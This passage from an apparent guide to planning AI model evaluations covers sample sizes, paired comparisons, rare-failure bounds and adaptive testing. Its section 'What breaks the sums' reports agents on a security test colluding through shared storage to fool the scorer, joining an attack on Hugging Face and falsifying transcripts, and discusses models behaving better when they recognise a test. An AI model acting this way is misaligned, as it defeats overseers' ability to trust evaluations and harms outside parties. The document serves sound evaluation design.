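Adding tasks or trials does not remove every error. Many tests use another AI model to grade the answers, and this judge may score one model's style higher than another's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that more tasks do not reduce this error, because the same preference affects every task. The evaluator needs more judges, or human grades for a random sample of answers to estimate the bias.

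### The number of tasks for one score

For a single yes-or-no trial per task, the usual formula for a 95% interval with half-width *h* (half the distance between its ends) is

n = 1.96² p(1−p) / h²

where *p* is the success rate that the planner expects. If the old version succeeded 10% of the time, and the planner wants a half-width of 5 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 tasks after rounding up.

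If the new model succeeds half the time, those 139 tasks measure its score less precisely, with a half-width of 8.3 points instead of 5. The evaluator can still tell that the model has improved greatly, because the interval of roughly 42% to 58% is far above 10%. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the half-width is 5 points again, because *p*(1−*p*) is the same at 10% and 90%.

In the worst case, a rate of 50%, a half-width of 5 points requires 385 tasks, 2.8 times as many as under the forecast. A planner who thinks that a rate of 30% is plausible, but nothing closer to 50%, still needs 323 tasks, only 62 fewer than in the worst case. If there is any real chance of a jump, planning for 385 is usually simplest, unless each task takes days of expert work to write.

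### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each task and analyze the differences. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. Miller's formula for the number of tasks in such a paired comparison is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

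Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% error rate in a two-sided test, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power *z*₂ is 0.84. The term ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The σ² terms are the trial-to-trial variances of models A and B, and *K* is again the number of trials per task.

Miller worked an example with a difference of 3 points, no trial-to-trial variation and ω² = 1/9, which gives 969 tasks. But the example assumes two models whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5, so ω² should be 1/12 and the number of tasks 727. Trial-to-trial variation has a much larger effect. If each model's σ² is 1/6, as it is for such models when trials are scored as right or wrong, the comparison needs 3,634 tasks with one trial per task and 1,018 with ten.

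Miller suggested estimating these terms from earlier evaluations that ran many trials per task. An evaluator can rerun the old model to measure its σ², but nobody knows a new model's σ² or how closely its strengths and weaknesses match the old model's. The closeness of that match goes into ω² and is the hardest to guess after a change of training method.

A simpler version of the formula, for one yes-or-no trial per task, shows how a wrong guess about the correlation changes the number of tasks needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) considered two models that succeed on 65% and 60% of tasks. Detecting the gap takes 1,028 tasks if their results have a correlation of 0.3, but 1,468 if the new model's failures are unrelated to the old one's, so that the correlation is zero. A planner with no record can assume zero, which is safe unless the new model tends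 to fail where the old one succeeded. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that paired analysis typically needed less than half as many tasks as treating the two sets of results as unrelated.

Kotawala also warned of an easy mistake with common sample-size calculators. Several report the number of tasks per model for an unpaired comparison. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives 515 tasks in this example, half the correct number.

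A large jump in performance between models is easier to detect. About 17 tasks are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time, even if their results are uncorrelated. The comparison is harder when a new model performs almost like its predecessor. Kotawala looked at the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro and found that four were too small to detect with 80% power, even with the benchmark's 12,032 questions.

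There is also no standard share of a benchmark that an evaluator can run to save money. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reports that reproducing the comparisons a full benchmark supports took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved.

Sometimes the decision depends on showing that two systems perform about equally well. The test should then start from the hypothesis that they differ by more than some margin, for the same reason that a safety test starts by assuming the system is dangerous. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a smaller version of a model is as good as the original, because a non-significant difference often just means that the test was too small.

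*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used such a test to check whether scaffolds change a model's scores on safety benchmarks. It set a margin of 2 points, which it treated as the smallest difference that could affect a deployment decision, and declared two setups equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lay within that margin. Four of 12 comparisons passed. On a benchmark of social bias, for example, one scaffold changed the score by −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.3, while another changed it by about −7.6 points.

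### Tasks that come in groups

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent, but many are not. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a hacking test may set several tasks in the same simulated network. A model that misunderstands the passage or can't get into the network will do badly on the whole group, so the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

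The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. It was 1.1 times the ordinary standard error on RACE-H and 1.9 times on MGSM, which repeats the same questions in several languages. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error.

When tasks come in groups, the number of tasks needed is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m*−1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the worst-case plan for one score grows from 385 tasks to 847.

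In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the size of this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Adding problems from the same templates would hardly have helped, because ρ was about 0.74. Qiu calculated that going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by about 2%.

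The real software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 code repositories, were much less alike, with ρ typically below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

The evaluator needs to know ρ before the test, but it depends on both the model and the benchmark. Across 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, that gives a design effect of 1.1 to 2.4. Qiu found that results from ten other agents predicted the increase in standard deviation for a typical agent to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories and the calculation accounted for the small number of repositories. But Qiu picked the ten agents at random instead of using the oldest ones, and forecasting is easier when the hidden results are chosen at random.

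A planner who has no estimate of ρ can assume the worst case of 1, in which a whole group provides no more information than a single task. The plan then needs 385 groups, however many tasks each contains. That many groups is often impractical, but the calculation shows that the budget should go to new passages, networks or repositories before more tasks about the old ones.

### Intervals for small tests

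The sample-size formulas rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is good enough for planning but can mislead in the analysis of a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates, evenly spread between 0 and 100%, and simulated 200 tests for each at four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks. Even with 100 tasks, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the evaluator were certain the model could never succeed.

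The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval from a Beta(1, 1) prior both had coverage close to 95% at every sample size. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than necessary. The comparison slightly favors the Bayesian method because the simulated success rates followed exactly the distribution that its prior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally remained at least as good as the textbook interval's. An evaluator facing a possible jump therefore loses little by using a prior that ignores earlier versions.

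In the simulations with grouped tasks, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size.

For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues again recommended a Bayesian method. Arawjo's later simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* support using the Bonett–Price interval instead when results are yes-or-no. This method counts the tasks that only the first model solved and the tasks that only the second solved, then adds one to each count before calculating the difference. Its coverage was better in the worst cases, and it can be computed without simulation. No version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage on such data, even with 100 tasks.

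### Pilot runs

An evaluator who can't trust the old version's numbers can get new ones from a pilot, a small first run of the new model on tasks drawn at random from the same pool as the main test. The evaluator puts the pilot's results into the sample-size formula and adjusts the plan. Statisticians call this sample-size re-estimation.

The plan for 139 tasks assumed a 10% success rate. If the new model succeeds on 25 of the first 50 tasks, the formula now gives 385 tasks, so the evaluator runs another 335. A pilot of 50 tasks will nearly always show the need for a much larger sample if the true rate is 50%, because the observed rate will nearly always fall between 36% and 64%, and every rate in that range calls for at least 355 tasks.

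Low success rates are harder to plan for. If the true rate is 10%, a pilot of 50 tasks might easily show one success or nine, and the formula would then give a sample size of 31 tasks or 227. It is safer to use the value closest to 50% within the pilot's confidence interval. Five successes in 50 give a Wilson interval of 4% to 21%, and planning for 21% takes about 255 tasks.

For a paired comparison, the evaluator should use the pilot to estimate how often the two models get different results on the same task. If earlier pairs of models disagreed on 20% of tasks, the evaluator might plan for about 1,740 tasks, with one trial each, to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. If the pilot then shows disagreement on 40%, the test needs about 3,480. The evaluator can count disagreements without looking at which model did better, so adjusting the sample size based only on that count has little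 effect on the error rate.

A threshold test has no such separation, because the success rate that determines the sample size is also the quantity under test. An evaluator who adds tasks after a disappointing pilot and stops after an encouraging one gets an extra chance at a lucky result. The simplest protection is to leave the pilot out of the final analysis and run the main test on new tasks. The false-clearance rate then stays at 5% whatever sample size the evaluator chooses. A later section covers methods for repeated looks at the data, which let the evaluator keep the pilot's results in the analysis.

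A pilot must be larger to estimate ρ than to estimate a success rate. In Qiu's experiments with GSM-Symbolic, pilots based on six source questions gave predictions of the increase in standard deviation that ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15 questions, the predictions ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. The larger pilot used 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one complete evaluation of 100 problems, so it would be worthwhile only if the evaluator could use the results for several tests. Such reuse is doubtful for a model unlike its predecessors or successors, and collecting tasks from more sources in the first place may take fewer resources.

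### Averaging power over a forecast

Power is the chance of success for one assumed true value. The 100-task threshold test has 88% power if the model's true rate is 10%, but the planner doesn't know the true rate. Assurance accounts for this uncertainty by averaging the power over a prior for the true rate. The planning distribution from the previous section can serve as that prior.

Suppose the planner gives the new model a 20% chance of having a true success rate of 5%, a 40% chance of 10%, a 20% chance of 15%, and a 20% chance of having jumped to 50%. The assurance of the 100-task test is

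0.2 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62

So the chance of clearing the model is 62%, below the 88% that the planner would quote from the best guess alone. Part of the shortfall comes from the possibility that the model's true success rate is 15%, and running more tasks can reduce that part. With 400 tasks, the evaluator can clear a model that succeeds on 66 or fewer. The power at 15% then rises from 35% to about 82%, and the assurance rises from 62% to 76%.

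Assurance can never exceed 80% at any sample size, so a 90% target would be impossible to meet. This is because the planner believes there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the test should not clear it. For a safety test, a more useful measure is the probability of clearing the model if it is below the threshold, which is 77% with 100 tasks and 95% with 400.

These figures are only as accurate as the planner's guess about the jump, but a bad guess does limited harm because the analysis does not use the prior. If the planner gave the jump too little weight, the evaluator will fail to clear models more often than expected, but the risk of clearing a model at or above the threshold will stay below 5%.

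## Showing that a rare failure is rare

For some dangers, an evaluator needs evidence that a model almost never does something, such as giving a stranger instructions for making a nerve agent. Each occurrence is a failure, a term from safety equipment testing, and a trial without one is clean. The evaluator hopes to see no failures, and has to work out how strongly a run of clean trials shows that failures are rare.

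If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that *p* is below 1%, the evaluator needs enough trials that a model failing 1% of the time would come through clean at most 5% of the time. Setting 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

so 299 clean trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A good approximation is 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The 14-task test for a 20% threshold comes from the same formula.

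As with the 100-task threshold test, a jump can't push the false-clearance rate above the planned 5%. But the test is hard on good models. One that fails 0.1% of the time, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. An evaluator can allow one failure, in which case the chance of passing is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to keep the chance of clearing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%, compared with 299 trials for a test that allows none. The longer test passes a model with a 0.1% failure rate 92% of the time, up from 74%. The evaluator has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. Starting with 299 trials and adding another 174 only if exactly one fails raises the false-clearance rate from 5% to 7.6%.

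### Borrowing clean trials from an earlier version

A Bayesian analysis that ignores earlier versions gives almost the same number. With a Beta(1, 1) prior for the failure rate, *n* clean trials leave a probability of 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ that the rate is above 1%, which falls below 5% after 298 trials. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) quotes the figure for a stricter claim, which is 4,602 clean trials for 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

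Suppose an earlier version had no failures in 200 trials, and the evaluator counts those trials as if the new version had run them. The prior becomes Beta(1, 201), and 98 new trials without a failure are enough. The evaluator could also give the old trials partial weight. In a made-up example, *Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016) gives 17 earlier tests of a bomb the weight of seven. The last three columns show the chance that a new version passes, depending on its true failure rate.

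| Weight of the 200 old trials | New trials | Fails 0.1% | Fails 1% | Fails 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 74% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Half | 198 | 82% | 14% | 1.8% |
| Full | 98 | 91% | 37% | 14% |

A version that fails exactly 1% of the time passes 37% of the time with full borrowing, compared with 5% without it. Borrowing is still defensible if new versions resemble old ones, because such a version is then unlikely. Under the Beta(1, 201) distribution from the old record, the chance that the rate is above 1% is only 13%. But suppose half of new versions fail 0.1% of the time and the other half have jumped to 2%. Then 13% of the versions that pass the 98-trial test have the 2% failure rate, although the analyst's posterior probability of a rate above 1% is only 5%. Among versions that pass the 298-trial test, 0.3% have the 2% failure rate.

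The results will not warn the evaluator either, because the old trials and the new ones are all clean and so agree perfectly.

### Rates too low to test

It takes roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below *p*, so showing that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts takes about three million trials. Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system at that limit fails on average once every ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

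They also checked whether the trend in failure rates as bugs were removed could replace the missing test time. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

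Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failing, it has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. For trials, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that the next *m* are all clean after *n* clean ones is (*n*+1)/(*n*+*m*+1). A model that has passed 2,995 trials, enough to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, therefore has a 50% chance of getting through its next 2,995 uses without a failure and a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million.

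A developer's good record adds only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. If a development method has produced *n* successful products and no bad ones, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n*+1)/(*n*+2), which is 92% after ten successes. This estimate assumes the next product is of the same kind as the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They concluded that a claim of extreme reliability has to rest mostly on what the assessor believed before the test.

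Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because evaluators can run thousands of copies at once. A large developer can run three million short prompts, but not three million hacking tasks that each take hours.

When testing cannot support a reliability claim, engineers try to design the system so that a weaker claim is enough. Bishop and colleagues describe how experts on the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted a figure of one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and later tests supported that figure. An AI developer can similarly put a filter behind a model. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses and the filter misses 1% of harmful outputs, the pair fails once in 100,000, but only if the filter does no worse on the model's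 actual failures than on other harmful outputs. That assumption is risky because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The evaluator should therefore measure the filter on outputs from prompts that made the model fail.

### Taking the worst prior

If the claim rests partly on prior belief, it matters how much of that belief the assessor can defend. Few people could justify every detail of a full prior such as Beta(1, 201). Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements of prior belief, then uses the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic result.

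Suppose an expert is 99% sure that some software fails less than once in 100,000 uses. The worst prior puts the remaining 1% on software that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use is about one in 100. Bishop and colleagues found this approach very unforgiving until the assessor adds evidence from clean trials, which rule out software that always fails. The worst prior then moves the doubtful 1% to a rate low enough to have survived the test but high enough to do damage. If the assessor is 1 − α sure that the rate is at most *y*, the worst-case chance of failure after *n* clean trials is

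[y(1−y)ⁿ(1−α) + z(1−z)ⁿα] / [(1−y)ⁿ(1−α) + (1−z)ⁿα]

where *z* is whichever rate makes the result largest. For an assessor who is 90% sure that a model fails at most 0.1% of the time, the answer is 10.1% before any trials, 0.113% after 300 clean ones and 0.101% after 3,000. It never falls below 0.1%, because the assessor has said nothing about rates lower than that.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a new version of an old system. The assessor states how sure they are that the old version's failure rate is below some level, and how sure they are that the new version is no worse. In the example below, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most 0.1% of the time. Each entry is the new version's worst-case chance of failing on its next trial.

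| Clean trials of the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | Certain it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

A few clean trials help a lot, but again no number of them gets below 0.1%. Littlewood and colleagues could remove that limit if the assessor gave some probability to the old system never failing. This can be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it seems hard to defend for a language model, whose outputs are partly random.

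Their most surprising result is that an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse than the old one will be too optimistic if they reuse the old version's distribution as the prior. In one example, the old version's average failure rate is about 0.1%. After 100,000 clean trials of the new version, the reused prior gives a failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The gap arises because an improvement may have turned a system that fails often into one that fails just rarely enough to pass, and clean trials rule out the first kind of system much more firmly than the second.

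For a frontier model, the doubtful assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Lowering confidence in that assumption from 90% to 50% raises the worst case after 300 clean trials from 0.114% to 0.195%, which is tolerable. But if the evaluator's confidence in the new version is no greater than their doubt about the old one, the method gives no useful limit, whatever the trial results. An evaluator who suspects that the new version is much worse is better off with the 299-trial test.

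The worst prior also depends on which quantity is being calculated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another produces optimistic errors. For example, a developer who wants the probability that the first million uses will be free of failures can't reuse the prior that gives the worst average failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst cases for that kind of question.

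### Extrapolating from the worst few prompts

Counting the trials without failures leaves out how likely each prompt was to cause one. A prompt that the model refused may have had no chance of causing a failure, or it may have had a 1-in-50 chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in probability to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test.

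One forecasting method first estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one output sampled for that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. It then converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), takes the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line relating a score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the study of how the largest values in a sample behave, gives some reason to expect a straight line but does not guarantee one.

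Along the line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 1% of the time. The factor is then two-thirds, and the forecasts are 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used as few as 100 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error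 was below two percentage points. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

Those forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute from a model's internal probabilities. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In some cases, no prompt in the small set worked more than half the time, but some prompt in the larger set did. A developer would most want to know about these cases, and the forecasts missed 25% of them.

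The method uses only the new model's own outputs, so it would work just as well after a jump. Its accuracy record comes from older models, but an evaluator can check it on the new one by using 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 and then running the 10,000. The ten highest scores also have to come from the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The behavior has to appear at least occasionally in repeated sampling, because there is nothing to fit if every sampled output is clean.

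Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expected the method to work at that scale, but nobody can confirm it before release.

### What breaks the sums

The formulas for clean trials assume that the trials are independent, that the prompts represent real use, and that the grader notices every failure. Two of these assumptions failed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym security test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to fool the scorer, and about 700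 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When agents can communicate like this, their trials are not independent, because one agent's discovery can change the results of hundreds of others.

Suppose 300 trials run in 30 groups of ten, and one agent's failure always spreads to its whole group. If 1% of groups fail, each trial still has a 1% failure rate, but the test has no failures 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. Even a small doubt about independence matters. If there is a 10% chance that all the trials share a single outcome, a model with a 1% failure rate passes the 299-trial test 14% of the time, and extra trials cannot bring that below 9.9%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can include such doubts in conservative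 Bayesian inference. It is usually easier to remove the doubt by running agents on separate machines with no shared storage and checking the network logs afterwards.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. If a grader misses one failure in five, because of falsified records or for any other reason, the false-clearance rate of the 299-trial test rises from 5% to 9%, and the evaluator needs 373 clean trials to bring it back down to 5%.

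Unrepresentative prompts cause errors that more trials can't reduce. If a test leaves out a kind of prompt that makes up 2% of real use, the model might fail on all of that 2% without the test detecting it. An evaluator who has shown a failure rate below 1% on the rest can then claim only that the overall rate is below about 3%. Deliberate attackers make the problem worse because they search for prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers, and left changes in the mix of prompts to later work. For ordinary users, they suggested drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, although a new model may attract new uses.

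A model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. A model that fails 1% of the time in real use, but recognizes half the trials and never fails on those, passes the 299-trial test 22% of the time. If it recognizes them all, it always passes. The ExploitGym agents show that models can take grading into account. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained an answer, and they planned accordingly. An evaluator can compare prompts written for the test with prompts copied from real use, but learns nothing from the comparison if neither set produces a failure.

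A limited release to real users avoids much of this problem because the trials are genuine use. But Littlewood and Strigini's calculation still applies. After 10,000 uses without a failure, and with no other evidence, there is a 50% chance of a failure in the next 10,000. A gradual release is therefore suitable only for failures that the developer can accept happening once.

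## Choosing task difficulty when ability is unknown

Evaluators tend to build a test from tasks that the last model passed about half the time. If the new model is much more capable, it may pass nearly all of them, and the evaluator can't tell a large improvement from an enormous one. Testers call this a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the opposite problem, in which models fail nearly every task, so they all look equally weak. Adding tasks of the same difficulty improves the measurement only slowly, so the evaluator needs harder tasks to fix a ceiling effect and easier ones to fix a floor effect.

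### How much information a task provides

Item response models put a model's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of passing, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. The two-parameter model gives each task a discrimination, *a*, as well:

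p = σ(a(θ − b))

If *a* is large, the chance of passing rises steeply once ability reaches the task's difficulty. A task with garbled instructions may have an *a* near zero, because strong models fail it almost as often as weak ones.

Fisher information measures how much a result narrows down the AI system's ability. In the two-parameter model it is *a*²*p*(1−*p*). With *a* = 1, a task that the system has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25 units, and one with a 98% chance provides 0.0196. A hundred tasks at 98% therefore provide about as much information as eight at 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

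When a score is measured in percentage points, success rates near 50% require the largest samples to estimate, because *p*(1−*p*) is greatest there. A score near 98% is more precise, but it barely changes with ability. One more unit of ability raises a 98% success rate to only 99.3%, compared with an increase from 50% to 73%.

Multiple-choice tasks provide less information because an AI system can pass by guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-parameter model that includes a minimum pass rate for each task. If that minimum is 25% and *a* = 1, a task can provide at most about 0.15 units of information.

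### A pilot over the whole range

Suppose the old model has an ability of 0, every task has *a* = 1, and the evaluator knows each task's difficulty. The table compares three ways of choosing 100 different tasks, each tried once. One plan uses only tasks at the old model's level, and another spreads the tasks evenly over difficulties from −3 to 7. The third spreads a 20-task pilot over that range, then uses 80 tasks with difficulties close to the pilot's estimate of the new model's ability. The last three columns give the approximate standard error of the new model's estimated ability.

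| New model's ability | Pass rate on old-level tasks | All at old level | Spread evenly | Pilot, then 80 near the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

A gain of 3 units is realistic, since GPT-6 Astra's standard ARC-AGI-3 score was 3 log-odds units higher than its predecessor's. At an ability of 5, the model has a 51% chance of passing all 100 old-level tasks. If it passes them all, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its ability is above 3.5.

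The pilot plan is nearly as precise as a perfectly matched test at every ability in the table, but it needs a much larger stock of tasks. If "close" means within one unit, the evaluator needs 80 tasks for every two units of difficulty, or 400 over the whole range, although each model attempts only 100. Because the plan reduces the number of trials but not the work of writing tasks, an evenly spread test is a better choice when tasks are hard to write and trials are easy to run.

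The evaluator holds the hardest tasks in reserve. These have to be ready before the model arrives, because writing a long task, checking its scoring and timing people on it can take longer than the evaluator has before release. The planning distribution gives a rough idea of how hard the reserve tasks should be. If the model passes the hardest pilot tasks, the evaluator moves straight to the reserve, and if it passes those too, the result is a lower limit on its ability. A few very easy tasks are also useful, because failures on them may point to a broken tool or a confusing prompt.

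When the evaluator matches task difficulty to each model's ability, every model will pass about half of its tasks, so the raw pass rate is a poor measure of ability. The evaluator has to report an ability estimate instead, or a predicted pass rate on a fixed set of tasks.

For a danger threshold, tasks should be about as hard as the dangerous activity, whatever the model's ability. A model far above the threshold will pass nearly all of them, but this ceiling effect doesn't make the decision uncertain. The 5% limit on false clearance in the earlier 100-task test depended on a random sample of dangerous tasks. An evaluator who instead picks tasks by difficulty and converts the estimated ability back into a success rate can rely on that limit only if the item response model is correct.

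### Adaptive testing

Computerized adaptive testing chooses each new task using the results so far. Li and colleagues' system starts with a task of average difficulty and re-estimates the model's ability after each result. It then picks at random from the five unused tasks that would provide the most information at that ability. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 tasks and a maximum of 500. The task difficulties came from the results of more than 3,000 open models.

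On HellaSwag, a set of 5,600 commonsense questions, the system used 41 tasks on average with its strictest limit. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random tasks. On WinoGrande, another commonsense test, it used 70 tasks, and the error was 0.155 compared with 0.167. After conversion back to percentage scores, the errors were 2.0 points against 2.4 on HellaSwag and 4.8 against 4.9 on WinoGrande. So the main benefit was that it needed fewer trials, with little gain in the accuracy of the score. (Choosing questions purely to estimate a whole benchmark's score is a different problem, which a later section covers.)

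Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models still in training. According to Li and colleagues, it uses a fixed number of tasks, estimates their difficulty from the results of 102 models, and greatly reduces how often a model is given a low-quality task. Mislabeled questions tend to have low discrimination, so a method that selects informative tasks avoids them.

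Anyone evaluating a new model needs to know whether difficulties estimated from old models still apply. Li and colleagues checked this on ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. When they used difficulties estimated from 2,998 models released before May 2024, the average ability error on 322 later models was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random. The increase is moderate, but these were open models from a short period, and nothing suggests that any of them had jumped in ability as GPT-6 Astra did.

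A larger jump in ability would leave an evaluator short of hard tasks. Li and colleagues removed tasks on which results hardly varied, including any that every model failed. This is sensible for ranking existing models, since a task they all fail can't separate them. But an evaluator would want those tasks in reserve. Results from earlier models show that the tasks are too hard for those models, but not how hard they are.

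The prior can also bias the ability estimate. Adaptive tests often start from a bell curve centered on the average earlier model, with a standard deviation of 1. If a new model's true ability is 5 above that average and the test stops at a standard error of 0.3, the prior pulls the estimate down by about 0.4. The evaluator can use a wider prior, or use the prior only to choose tasks and leave it out of the final estimate.

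### Difficulty measured in human time

METR gets its difficulties from people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. In the version that METR (2026) described in March, a model's chance of passing a task of length *t* is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model passes half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β = 1, the odds of passing are simply *h*/*t*. A model with a two-hour horizon then passes 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes in this example.

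This is a two-parameter model that uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and gives each AI model, rather than each task, its own slope. It is especially useful after a jump because reserve tasks can be placed on the difficulty scale before any model has solved them.

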